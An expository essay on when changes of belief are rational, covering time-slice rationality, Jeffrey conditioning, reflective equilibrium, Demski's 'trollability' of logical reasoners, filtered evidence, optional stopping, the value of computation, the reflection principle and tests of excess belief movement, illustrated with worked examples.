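Some philosophers deny that a change of mind can be irrational in itself. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that when we judge rationality, a person's relation to her earlier self is not importantly different from her relation to someone else. In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book on the subject, Lenman sets out the book's two central claims: that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time, and that a person should treat her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes as she treats her beliefs about other people's attitudes. Sarah Moss defends a similar view, on which a person's mental state at a given moment fully determines whether she is rational then.

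On this view, Ruth's credence on Monday should influence her on Friday only as much as the opinion of an equally thoughtful stranger would. She may want to consider why she thought differently on Monday, but she doesn't have to justify the change to anyone. If a credence of 0.7 fits everything she has in mind on Friday, she is equally rational whether she reached it by reflection or by taking a pill she has since forgotten.

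Hedden's view conflicts with conditionalization, which relates new credences to old ones. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, defends rules about how credences should change. He imagines a creature made by joining one-second segments of many different rational people in random order. Each segment would pass Hedden's test, but nobody would call the whole creature rational. One argument for the time-slice view is that people may have no access to their earlier credences. Schwarz answers that conditionalization is a rule for how a state of mind should develop, and a mind can develop that way without keeping a record of its old credences or looking them up to adjust them. Podgorski likewise argues, in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, that rules governing mental processes survive Hedden's objections. Time-slice theorists can also accept some rules of reasoning, provided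 the rules are justified by the states of mind they tend to produce.

Schwarz accepts, as a surprising consequence of his position, that rational people sometimes shouldn't proportion their beliefs to their present evidence. Suppose a machine makes a perfect copy of Ruth sitting in her kitchen, including all her apparent memories. If her evidence consists of how things seem to her, it fits being the copy just as well as being the original, so proportioning her belief to it would give her credence 0.5 that she is the copy. But before the machine ran, she was confident that she was an ordinary woman with a past, and she already knew that it would run. Schwarz thinks she should stay confident, because nothing she has learned since should have made her doubt this.

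If she doesn't, she will predictably lose money. On Monday she would pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she ever went to school. After the machine had run, she would sell it back for 60 cents, because she might be the copy, who never went to school. She could also manipulate her own beliefs. Schwarz's example is someone who fears that a lump in their neck is cancer, but Ruth could use the same trick to ease her conscience about eating lamb. If she had 100 copies made, all of which seemed to remember eating lamb although none ever had, she should then be about 99% confident that she had never eaten it.

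One could object that only the original has real memories, and that these are part of her evidence. Schwarz gives another case, in which this makes no difference. A coin has a 99% chance of landing heads. While Ruth and her friend Pedro are asleep, a machine will split Pedro into 99 people if the coin lands heads, or split Ruth into 99 if it lands tails. Either way, 100 people will wake up in 100 identical rooms.

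Before going to sleep, Ruth should have credence 0.99 in heads. When she wakes up, she can tell that she isn't Pedro or one of his copies. Only one room in 100 contains someone else if the coin landed heads, compared with 99 if it landed tails. If she goes by her present evidence alone, this multiplies the odds on tails by 99, which cancels the 99-to-1 odds on heads and leaves her at 0.5. But she always knew that she would wake up as someone other than Pedro. Schwarz concludes that she should stay at 0.99, although she has lost no evidence and her present evidence supports only 0.5.

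Someone committed to following present evidence can accept 0.5 and call Ruth's situation unlucky. Schwarz has little hope of persuading such people, but his cases show that their policy can require a person to change her mind in ways she knows in advance will probably take her further from the truth.

His argument relies on the principle that a person shouldn't revise a belief in response to information she had rationally considered irrelevant to it. In the sheep case, a strict application of this principle would keep Ruth at 0.3, since she learned nothing relevant all week. But Schwarz allows that there may be exceptions for people who have reason to doubt their own rationality, or who can improve their beliefs without new evidence. His main concern is that people shouldn't throw away information they already have, and Ruth can keep all of hers while reconsidering what it supports.

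### Changes that no learned fact explains

Richard Jeffrey, who tried to repair Garber's solution to the problem of old evidence, developed a theory called radical probabilism that leaves more room for changes like Ruth's. In one of his examples, someone sees a cloth in dim light. She may come away with credence 0.8 that it is red, but be unable to name anything she has learned for certain that would justify that number. Conditionalization doesn't apply here, because it requires a proposition learned with certainty.

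Jeffrey's first step was a rule for passing such a change on to other beliefs. If the credence in A changes to c, then for any other claim B,

Cr_new(B) = c × Cr_old(B given A) + (1 − c) × Cr_old(B given not A).

Let A be the claim that killing the sheep is wrong, and B the claim that buying lamb is wrong. Suppose Ruth's credence in B is 0.9 given A and 0.2 given not A. When her credence in A was 0.3, her credence in B was 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. When her credence in A rises to 0.7, her credence in B rises to 0.69.

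The rule assumes that Ruth still sees the same connection between killing and buying, but Jeffrey didn't think she always had to. The usual betting argument for conditionalization works only if her betting opponent knows in advance how she will revise her credences. If nobody can foresee how she will respond to a week of thought, the opponent can't arrange the bets, so it can be rational for her to change her view of the connection too.

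Abram Demski, who wrote with Bloom about betting on a digit of pi, restates Jeffrey's theory using virtual evidence, an idea that the computer scientist Judea Pearl also championed. Virtual evidence is a Bayes factor without a proposition attached to it. Ruth revises her credences as if she had learned something 5.4 times more probable if the killing is wrong than if it isn't, though she has learned no such proposition. A practical advantage is that multiplying by factors gives the same result in any order, whereas setting one credence to 0.6 and then another can give a different result from setting them in the opposite order. If one line of thought doubles Ruth's odds and an independent one triples them, her odds go up sixfold in either order. She has to make sure that the second isn't just the first in different words.

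Demski is mainly interested in thinking. A person usually can't foresee what an argument will show until she has worked through it, so her credences can change unpredictably even when she gets no new information from outside.

But virtual evidence can represent any change except one that starts from a credence of 0. If a pill took Ruth's credence from 0.3 to 0.7, that change would also have a factor of 5.4. She calculates the factor from the change, so it can't justify the change. Demski answers that a reasoner trusts what she will conclude by reasoning she considers sound, and needn't trust what a drug would make her believe. He admits that this is his interpretation of the theory and doesn't follow from its axioms.

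Radical probabilism does constrain Ruth. Her credences must obey the laws of probability at every moment, and she can't raise a credence of 0. On Monday, the expected value of her Friday credence should have been 0.3, a condition closely related to a theorem about which shifts can count as learning. She also can't swing between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, because a trader could profit from the swings, as one could if a logical inductor's prices did the same, even if nobody ever settled whether killing sheep is wrong. Radical probabilism therefore gives a partial answer to the objection about switching at will, since it forbids an endless series of unexplained switches but allows a single one.

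Logical induction, the version Demski favours, also requires credences to match actual frequencies in the long run. That helps little with Ruth's question, because no one ever announces which moral claims have turned out to be true.

### Making judgments and principles fit

Radical probabilism doesn't include a method for thinking about Ruth's question about the sheep. Many moral philosophers would recommend reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with the moral judgments she is confident of after calm thought, and looks for general principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until her judgments and principles are consistent and the principles account for the judgments. She may revise any judgment or principle, so she can end up with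 very different views from the ones she started with.

Suppose Ruth's view on Monday rested on the principle that killing is seriously wrong only if the victim has plans for the future. On Wednesday she realizes that newborn babies have no plans either. She is much surer that killing a baby is wrong than of the principle, so she gives up the principle and loses her main reason for thinking it acceptable to kill sheep. In this version, she does some logical learning, because she notices a conflict between things she already believed. She can also offer other people an explanation that she wouldn't have if the lost years had merely come to seem more important.

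She still had to decide how to resolve the conflict. She could have kept eating lamb by adopting a principle that protects any member of a species whose adults make plans. Reflective equilibrium doesn't determine which resolution she should choose, and Podgorski reports that White counts it among the views committed to permissivism.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that someone could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and still reach an unreasonable view. They imagine a person who starts out confident that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He could find principles that fit this judgment and adjust his other beliefs around it. Defenders of the method could admit only reasonable starting judgments, but then they would need some other account of what makes those judgments reasonable. In practice,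 just thinking about an attitude can also harden it, and a person's beliefs may come to fit together for that reason.

T. M. Scanlon's account of the method suggests a reply. He holds that reaching equilibrium justifies a belief only if the person made good judgments along the way, including about where to start and what to give up. No method of reasoning, conditionalization included, reliably leads from absurd starting points to sensible conclusions. This is a fair defence, but it means Ruth can't justify her 0.7 just by pointing out that her beliefs now agree with each other. She has to argue that her judgment about the baby deserved more confidence than her principle about plans, and that the principle protecting whole species is a worse repair.

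## Choosing which arguments to look at and when to stop

Ruth's change of mind about killing sheep depended partly on which thoughts came to her. On Wednesday she happened to think of newborn babies. If she had thought of insects instead, which her new view might also protect, she might have retreated from that view and ended the week near 0.3. She also stopped on Friday, though another week of thinking might have changed her mind again. Even someone who weighs every argument correctly has to decide which arguments to examine and when to stop.

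### Misleading someone with theorems

The axiom of choice, a standard assumption in set theory, implies that a ball can be cut into a few pieces and reassembled as two balls of the same size. A mathematician who learns this may reasonably trust the axiom less. Abram Demski proved that someone who picks such facts carefully (a "troll") can push her credence almost anywhere while telling her only truths. He named this weakness "trollability", as he recounts in *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

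The simplest proof is mainly Scott Garrabrant's. It concerns a mathematician who has credences in the sentences of ordinary arithmetic and conditionalizes on each theorem she sees proved. It makes three assumptions:

- Her credences obey the laws of probability as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned.
- A program can calculate them.
- She gives no theorem a credence of 0.

Let x be a sentence she is unsure about. The troll looks for a theorem t that she would consider no more likely than not if she supposed that x was true:

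P(t | x) ≤ 1/2.

There is always such a theorem. Suppose there weren't. Then P(t | x) would be above 1/2 for every theorem t. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a credence below 1/2 given x. A program could then calculate her credences given x and answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence.

No program that always answers "yes" or "no" can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. For any program that always answers, logicians can construct a sentence g that is true exactly when the program answers "no" to g. If the program answers "no", g is true and a record of the program's run proves it, so the answer should have been "yes". If the program answers "yes", the record refutes g, so the answer should have been "no".

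Having found t, the troll shows her a proof of "x implies t". This is a theorem because t is one, and anything implies a theorem. It rules out only the case where x is true and t is false. Her odds on x therefore change from P(x) / P(not x) to

P(x and t) / P(not x) = P(t | x) × P(x) / P(not x).

Since P(t | x) is at most 1/2, her odds at least halve.

Her new credences still satisfy the three assumptions, so the troll can do the same with another theorem. If she starts with a credence of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, ten steps bring the odds down to 9 to 1,024 or lower, which is a credence below 1%. The troll can then raise her credence again with theorems of the form "not x implies t". If nobody settles x, the troll can keep doing this forever. If x is itself a theorem, the troll can make her almost certain that it is false until someone shows her a proof of it.

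Each of her updates is correct, but she goes wrong because the troll shows her that x implies a claim she is unsure of, without showing her that the claim is true anyway. Suppose the claim is t, and she has credence 1/2 in it whether or not x is true. Learning "x implies t" lowers her credence in x from 90% to about 82%. But "not x implies t" is also a theorem, and if the troll showed her that too, her credence in x would return to 90% and she would become certain of t.

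### Misleading oneself

Demski worries less about real trolls than about reasoners who do this to themselves. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, he explains that the troll stands for a bad order in which a reasoner might find proofs through its own search. A mathematician working alone has to prove theorems in some order, and if she hopes to refute x, she will naturally spend her time deriving consequences from x.

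The troll doesn't have to pick the consequences cleverly. Demski considers a variant in which the reasoner updates on the fact that a sentence is provable, and x is a sentence that nobody can prove or refute. The troll can simply go through all the theorems of arithmetic and announce, for each theorem t, that x implies t. Some announcements hardly affect the reasoner's odds on x, but together they push the odds towards 0. The same strategy works against every reasoner of this kind.

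If a reasoner could predict each of the troll's announcements almost perfectly, hearing it would hardly change her credences. But Demski shows that she can't learn to do this fast enough, even with much more computing power than the troll. If she could, her credences would give a program some chance of sorting all the sentences of arithmetic into true and false without ever contradicting a theorem, which is impossible.

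A reasoner is safe from an outside troll if she sticks to her own order and proves every theorem before the troll announces it. Her results then depend on whether that order is good.

### A prior that limits the damage

Sam Eisenstat found a set of starting credences, or prior, that a troll can't exploit in this way. He gives every sentence s a fixed chance μ(s) above 0, and the chances add up to 1. The mathematician imagines building an endless list of sentences. She draws them one at a time according to these chances, and draws again whenever a sentence contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Her credence in x is the probability that x appears in the list.

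When somebody proves a sentence s, she conditionalizes on the claim that nature's next announcement was s, and not merely on s. "x implies t" can still count against x, because it rules out some ways the list might continue. But the next announcement will be a new draw. As long as x remains unsettled, there is a chance of at least μ(x) that the next announcement is x itself, and a chance of at least μ(not x) that it is the negation of x. Whatever she has heard so far,

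μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x).

If both chances are 5%, no troll can move her credence below 5% or above 95%. Her credences also eventually settle, including those in sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Their final values depend on which sentences nature announces, not on the order in which it announces them. A logical inductor's prices settle too, though it doesn't set them by conditionalizing.

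A troll can still manipulate her in a weaker way. Because the chances add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1% or more. For nearly all the rest, the limits allow a troll to move her credence from below 1% to above 99% and back, though not to keep doing so forever.

The protection also has a drawback. After fifty arguments against x in a row, she still expects the next announcement to come from the same fixed chances, and doesn't suspect that someone is choosing the announcements. Her credence in x can never fall below μ(x) until someone refutes x, even though it can be sensible to doubt a conjecture more as its implausible consequences pile up, as mathematicians often do. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* extends the prior to requirements other than simple logical consistency, such as trust in the output of a particular program.

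### Allowing for how someone chose the arguments

A more natural remedy is to ask why one is hearing these arguments and not others. The Alignment Forum entry *Filtered evidence* describes evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis, and warns that such evidence may be very misleading but can still be useful.

Suppose a city pays a consultant to argue for a new tram line. Ten considerations bear on the question, and each independently favours the line with probability 2/3 if the line is a good idea and 1/3 if it is a bad one. The consultant presents three considerations in favour. If he had picked those three at random, the Bayes factor would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. But if he always presents three favourable considerations when he can find them, a councillor learns only that at least three of the ten are favourable. The probability of that is 99.7% if the line is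 a good idea and 70.1% if it is a bad one, so the Bayes factor is only about 1.4.

She can also learn from what he fails to say. If he finds only two favourable considerations, she can infer that the other eight are unfavourable, and the ten together count against the line by 64 to 1.

Someone who asks herself only what is good about the tram is in much the same position as the councillor, except that she does the consultant's job herself. This gives her the advantage of knowing how she searched, but she usually doesn't know how many considerations there were to find. If there were thirty instead of ten, she could almost always find three in favour, and she would learn practically nothing from finding them.

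No program can handle every case of this kind. A listener might trust a speaker completely and give at least a small credence to his reciting all the theorems of arithmetic in a certain order. After hearing enough of the list, she will be more than 99% confident that he is doing this. Since she trusts him, she will also be more than 99% confident of every theorem he has yet to recite, and less than 1% confident of every refutable sentence. If a program could calculate her credences, it could tell theorems from refutable sentences, which the trolling proof showed no program can do.

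She therefore has to distrust an honest speaker, rule out in advance that he is following this simple plan, have credences that don't fit together, or have credences that no program can calculate. Demski reached a similar conclusion in 2020 about how hard it is to reason about filtered evidence. The councillor avoids this difficulty by considering only a few ways the consultant might have chosen his arguments. Such a calculation is often worth doing, but the quality of its answer depends on her list of possibilities.

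### Stopping when the favoured side is ahead

Nadia has been offered a job abroad and hopes that taking it would make her happier. She starts with even odds that it would. She thinks of considerations one at a time, counts every one, and treats each as 2-to-1 evidence for the side it favours. She decides to keep going until the considerations in favour of the job lead by three, even if those against it are ahead for a while. When she stops, her odds will be 8 to 1, a credence of 89%.

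Suppose the considerations are worthless, so that each is equally likely to support either side whether or not the job would make her happier. Her running count then behaves like a tally of coin flips. The favoured side takes a lead of three within 20 considerations about half the time, and within 100 about 76% of the time. If she keeps going long enough, it is certain to reach that lead, and she will be 89% confident even though the considerations gave her no evidence.

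Now suppose the considerations really are 2-to-1 evidence, and the job would not make her happier. Each consideration favours the job with probability 1/3. Let r be the probability that the favoured side ever gains a lead of one. It can do so immediately, or it can fall one behind and then gain two, so

r = 1/3 + (2/3)r².

The solutions are 1 and 1/2, and the right one is 1/2 because the count tends to move against the job. For the job to lead by three, it has to make a net gain of one three times, which has a probability of (1/2)³, or 1/8. Even with unlimited time to think, Nadia has a 7/8 chance of never reaching her target.

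This is a case of Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states in general form. If a claim is false, the probability that the Bayes factor in its favour ever reaches 8 is at most 1/8, and for any other target k it is at most 1/k. The probability can be lower if the Bayes factor tends to jump past the target, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains. Nadia's factor only doubles or halves, so it can't jump past 8.

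Her credence of 89% is therefore correct when she reaches it. Suppose there are 1,600 people in her position, half of whom would be happier abroad. All 800 of them eventually reach a lead of three, and so do 100 of the other 800. Of the 900 who stop, 800, or 89%, would be happier abroad.

Statisticians call this practice optional stopping. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) proves under general conditions that it doesn't distort a Bayesian's odds. Once Nadia has listed all the considerations she went through, the fact that she stopped there follows from the list and her rule, so she learns nothing more from it. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that an experimenter can't fool people by hiding the stopping rule if they judge the results by Bayes factors. The same practice is cheating with p-values, the more common measure in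 science.

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder checked this by simulating 40,000 experiments, stopping each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or after 25 observations. The odds he calculated matched how often each hypothesis had produced the data. De Heide and Grünwald repeated and varied his simulations in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017), and found that the agreement can break down when researchers use convenient default assumptions that don't represent what they believe.

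Nadia has the same problem if 2 to 1 is only a convenient guess. She stops at 89% in every row of this table, but that credence is correct only in the top row.

| True weight of each consideration | Probability of ever leading by three if the job would not make her happier | Correct credence when she stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 12.5% | 89% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 30% | 77% |
| 1.2 to 1 | 58% | 63% |
| 1 to 1 (worthless) | 100% | 50% |

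Stopping when it suits her does no harm by itself, but if she has the weights wrong, it biases her towards the answer she hoped for. If she always examined exactly 20 worthless considerations, she would be misled about equally often in each direction. If she stopped as soon as either side led by three, she would also have no bias towards the job, but she would still become 89% confident in one of the answers, after an average of nine worthless considerations.

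A long list can be a sign that she is giving each consideration too much weight. If each one really were 2-to-1 evidence, one side would usually gain a clear lead quickly. Suppose she needs 43 considerations to reach her target, 23 in favour and 20 against. That record is about eight times more probable if the considerations are worthless than if they are 2-to-1 evidence. She should conclude that she has probably been giving them too much weight, and should be much less than 89% confident.

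### When more thinking is worth its cost

Nadia's rule for stopping depends on what she hopes to find. Pettigrew drew a better rule from I. J. Good's theorem, which is that she should think further only if the expected improvement in her decision is worth more than the time and effort it takes. In 1968 Good and James Matheson each proposed using the same idea to choose individual steps of a computation, and in the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a method for controlling computer programs.

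Their central quantity is the value of computation, which in its simplest form is that expected improvement minus the cost of the computation.

In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990), the program repeatedly performs whichever computation has the highest value, and it acts once no computation has a positive value.

This rule counteracts one-sided thinking, because a computation that can't change the choice isn't worth any time or effort. If Nadia already prefers to take the job, she gains nothing from a thought that could only confirm her preference. She should look into whatever might make her turn the job down, if doing so doesn't take too much time or effort. When a question has no practical consequences, thinking about it is worthwhile under this rule only if she values being right about it.

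Russell tested the rule in a program that played the board game Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead. His program won six of eight games against a version looking six moves ahead. It examined about 76,000 positions, while its opponent examined about 4.6 million.

This simple definition treats each computation as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, recognised that this assumption does not hold in general, although their Othello program did well with it. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, point out that the assumption tends to make a program stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change a decision.

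One of their examples, with prices added, shows how this happens. A program has to choose between two moves in a game. Move A wins half the time. Move B wins either a third or two thirds of the time, and the program gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. Winning is worth $1,000, and the program can pay $6 to simulate a game that starts with move B. Each simulated win doubles the odds that B is the better move, and each loss halves them, as Nadia's considerations were supposed to do.

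Before any simulation, each move is worth $500. A simulated win would raise the value of B to about $556, while a loss would lead the program to choose A, which is still worth $500. The first simulation therefore improves the decision by about $28 on average and costs $6.

Suppose the simulation is a win. One more simulation seems worthless, because another win would leave B ahead and a loss would only bring the two moves level. Under the simple definition, the program should therefore stop. But a run of losses could show that A is better, and with this penalty per simulation the best policy is to continue until wins and losses differ by two.

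| Policy | Average number of simulations | Average value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at once | 0 | $500.00 |
| Treat each simulation as the last | 1 | $521.78 |
| Continue until wins and losses differ by two | 3.6 | $528.40 |

A fuller definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids the mistake. The value of a computation is how much the decision is expected to improve if the program performs that computation and then continues in the best possible way, minus a penalty for all the computations involved.

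Hay and colleagues also prove that the number of computations a program runs should, on average, be no more than the value of knowing the full answer divided by the cost of one computation. Knowing how good move B is would be worth $83.33 and each simulation costs $6, so the program should run no more than about 14 simulations on average.

An individual decision has no such limit, because wins and losses can keep cancelling out. The program spends more than $83.33 in just under 1% of cases. Continuing is still right each time, because the program can't recover what it has spent and the next simulation is as useful as the first.

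Calculating the exact value of a computation can take more effort than the decision is worth, so practical systems use rough estimates. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to how much a language model reasons about a problem, and *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to AI agents that operate software through its screens, where checking a result also takes time.

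How well the rule works also depends on how accurately the program estimates how informative its computations are. If the simulated games had no bearing on the real one, a program that treated them as 2-to-1 evidence would still follow the same policy and spend $24 on average, but it would choose no better than a coin toss.

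## Why changes of mind should not be predictable

Nadia is 50% confident that the job abroad would make her happier, and she plans to keep thinking about it until she is 89% confident. If she weighs the considerations correctly, she has a 56% chance of getting there, and otherwise she becomes almost certain that the job wouldn't make her happier. Her expected credence is therefore still 50%. But if the considerations are worthless, she is sure to reach 89%, and anyone who knew this could predict which way she would change her mind. Bayesians treat this kind of predictability as a sign that something has gone wrong.

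### The reflection principle

The statistician Michael Goldstein and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced the reflection principle in 1983 and 1984. If a person supposes that she will later have credence r in a claim A, then on that supposition she should have credence r in A now:

Cr_now(A, given that Cr_later(A) = r) = r.

Averaging over all the values that r might take gives the martingale property, which is that her expected later credence equals her present credence.

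Conditionalization guarantees this. Take the person who has credence 0.2 that a friend is at home and is about to see whether his window is lit. There is a 30% chance that it is, which would raise her credence to 0.6. There is a 70% chance that it is dark, which would lower her credence to 0.02 / 0.7, or about 0.029. Her expected credence is therefore

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.029 = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2.

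The same holds for any evidence E. The first product is Cr(H and E), the second is Cr(H and not E), and their sum is Cr(H).

She can still predict that her credence will probably fall, because the window will probably be dark. A rise is less likely but would be larger, so the expected change is zero. The property also applies to thinking. If someone has credence 0.1 that a digit of pi is 7, computing the digit has a 10% chance of raising her credence to 1 and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0, so her expected credence is still 0.1.

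### Later opinions that deserve no trust

The reflection principle has well-known exceptions. A woman who is certain that she had soup for lunch today may expect to forget it within a year, and her credence that she had soup might then be 0.1. She shouldn't lower it to 0.1 now. Similarly, someone who knows that a drug will make her 90% confident that she can fly shouldn't become more confident of it beforehand.

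In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) lists forgetting, manipulation and misinformation as the usual sources of such cases. In each, the person's belief may change without her responding to new evidence. So philosophers often restrict the principle to changes in which someone gains information.

This restriction is easy to apply to the lit window but much harder to apply to Ruth's week of thinking about sheep, because she may not be able to name any fact she learned.

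### Learning that nobody can put into words

Huttegger approaches this problem by looking for an imaginary message that could have produced the same change. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell did this in 1982 for a single change from one set of credences to another. They found that when there are finitely many possibilities, a suitable message exists as long as no possibility goes from credence 0 to a positive credence. Like virtual evidence, this condition allows almost any change.

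Huttegger's theorem is more demanding because it covers all the credences a person might have ended up with. Let P be her present credences and P₁ to Pₙ the possible later ones. The whole set of changes can come from learning which of n messages is true if and only if there are weights B₁ to Bₙ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that for every possibility ω,

P(ω) = B₁P₁(ω) + ... + BₙPₙ(ω).

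In other words, her present credences must be a weighted average of the possible later ones. Suppose Ruth's week of thought could have taken her from 0.3 to either 0.7 or 0.1. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, these average to 0.3. The proof then constructs the messages by multiplying each later credence by its weight.

| | First message (she ends at 0.7) | Second message (she ends at 0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
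| Killing the sheep is wrong | 0.233 | 0.067 | 0.300 |
| It is not wrong | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| Total | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.000 |

If she conditionalized on the first message, her credence would become 0.233 / 0.333, or 0.7. The second message would take her to 0.1.

Now suppose she could only have ended at 0.5 or 0.7. No weighted average of these equals her initial 0.3, so no set of messages could have produced the changes, even messages in terms she doesn't understand. Huttegger takes this as a sign, at least to a first approximation, that the change didn't come from learning and was irrational. If every possible outcome of her thinking would raise her credence, she had a reason to raise it before she started.

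The same weights have to work for all her beliefs. On Monday she also had credence 0.41 that buying lamb is wrong. By Jeffrey's rule, that credence would become 0.69 if she ended at 0.7 and 0.27 if she ended at 0.1. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, these average to 0.41, as required. If it instead became 0.5 in the second case, the average would be 0.56, and the changes would not meet the requirement.

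So Ruth can be rational without being able to say what she learned. Huttegger recalls the philosopher Brian Skyrms's example of a machine whose credences shift in ways its engineer can't explain. The machine may be conditionalizing, in its machine code, on propositions the engineer can't access. A person may similarly be responding to something she isn't aware of, but only if her possible changes balance.

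Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Ruth would pass even if she changed her mind by taking a pill chosen at random, with a 1/3 chance of moving her to 0.7 and a 2/3 chance of moving her to 0.1. Huttegger accepts this and regards the condition as necessary but not sufficient for rational learning.

The weights also needn't match what she expects to happen. If on Monday she is 90% sure that she will end at 0.7, her expected credence is 0.64, yet the table above still exists. The weights must equal her Monday probabilities if the possibilities also specify her Friday credence and she will know that credence when she has it. The original reflection principle then follows.

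### How rare large changes should be

Nobody can observe the Fridays that Ruth didn't have, but the martingale property also limits how often large changes should happen. Suppose someone has credence a in a claim and will stop thinking about it if her credence ever reaches b. Let q be the probability that it does. Her expected final credence is at least q × b, because in all other cases it is at least 0. Since her expected final credence must equal a,

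q ≤ a / b.

| Starting credence | Credence reached | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 70% | 43% |
| 50% | 89% | 56% |

Someone who thinks a claim 5% likely should therefore become 95% confident of it in at most one case in 19. The same limit applies to a drop from 95% to 5%, so a credence that starts at 5% should rise to 95% and then fall back to 5% in at most one case in 361. Nadia meets her limit exactly if she has the weights right.

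Ruth's change is unremarkable by this standard. The bound is more useful to someone who keeps a record of many questions. If she starts at 5% on 190 unrelated claims, about 10 at most should ever reach 95%. If 40 do, she is either overreacting to arguments or starting with credences that are too low, and she can't tell which from the record. The record is also weaker evidence if the claims are closely related, because a single good argument might change her mind about all of them.

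### Movement and certainty

A person can also change her mind too much through many moderate changes, none of them rare by itself. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) developed a test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

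To see why, suppose a credence changes from p to p′. The squared change minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The expected value of p′ is p by the martingale property, so the right-hand side averages to zero. In the lit window example, the expected squared change is about 0.069, and uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.16 to 0.091.

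Now suppose somebody's credence goes from 0.5 to 0.9, then to 0.4, back to 0.9 and back to 0.5. The movement is

0.4² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.82.

The path has a total movement of 0.82, but uncertainty is 0.25 at both the start and the end, so it has not fallen. For a Bayesian, movement and the fall in uncertainty have to match only on average. Someone who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the answer has an expected total movement of 0.25, and this average can include a few very unsettled paths among many calm ones. Augenblick and Rabin show that a total above 5 is enough to reject Bayesian updating with 95% confidence. A finer argument lowers the limit to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true limit is about 1.31. A single path with a movement of 0.82 is below all of these. If a hundred independent paths averaged 0.82 with no fall in uncertainty, it would be very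 hard to believe that the person was updating rationally.

A long, steady rise in credence can also be rational. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, with the same small chance of making one each day. If an observer starts with credence 0.5 that he will win, her credence rises slightly each day he doesn't make a gaffe. Half the time it reaches 1 without ever falling. The small daily rises are balanced by the small daily risk of a drop to 0.

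The test can miss motivated drift. When p is 0.5, the factor (2p − 1) is zero, so the difference is zero wherever the credence goes next. A person who moved from 0.5 to 0.75 on every question would pass, although her changes are entirely predictable. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests are better at detecting drift towards a particular answer. The simplest is to measure the person's average change towards the answer she favours. Another is to check whether her starting credence predicts the change, as the Martingale Score does for language models.

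### Forecasters, baseball and betting

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. Random reporting errors could explain this only if their standard deviation were implausibly large, about 13 percentage points for a credence of 50%. The tendency also persisted within individuals. Among forecasters who made more estimates than average, the correlation between excess movement in the two halves of the year was 0.71.

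They also tested the baseball website Fangraphs, which estimates each team's chance of winning after every play from the results of similar situations in past games. Across 11,753 games, its estimates moved 7% less than they should have. One possible cause is that the game had changed. If leads had become safer than in the older games, the algorithm would underestimate the leading team's chance of winning. On the betting exchange Betfair, prices for 286,257 sporting events moved about 5% too much. The excess fell to about 1% when they left out very small trades.

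Excess movement can come from overreacting to new information or from neglecting what one already knew. The forecasters were following the news, so the data can't show how much of their excess movement came from the news and how much from second thoughts. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones.

The excess can be far larger when people think about their own prospects. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied the test to a nationally representative survey of wage expectations. Average movement was 518% of the fall in uncertainty, and their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the excess.

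### A case for predictable changes

People can often predict how their opinions will change. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to decide whether to do his graduate studies at Oxford or at Harvard. At that point he hadn't made up his mind whether statements that are true by definition really differ from statements that are true because of how the world is. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction and most at Harvard rejected it, so he could foresee how each choice would affect his view, even though the choice itself gave him no evidence about the question.

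Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable changes of mind can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person should be unsure how confident it ought to make her. He illustrates this with a word puzzle. The string P?A?ET can be completed to make "planet", while P?G?ER can't be completed at all. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows Haley a string for seven seconds. The string is completable if the coin lands heads and uncompletable if it lands tails.

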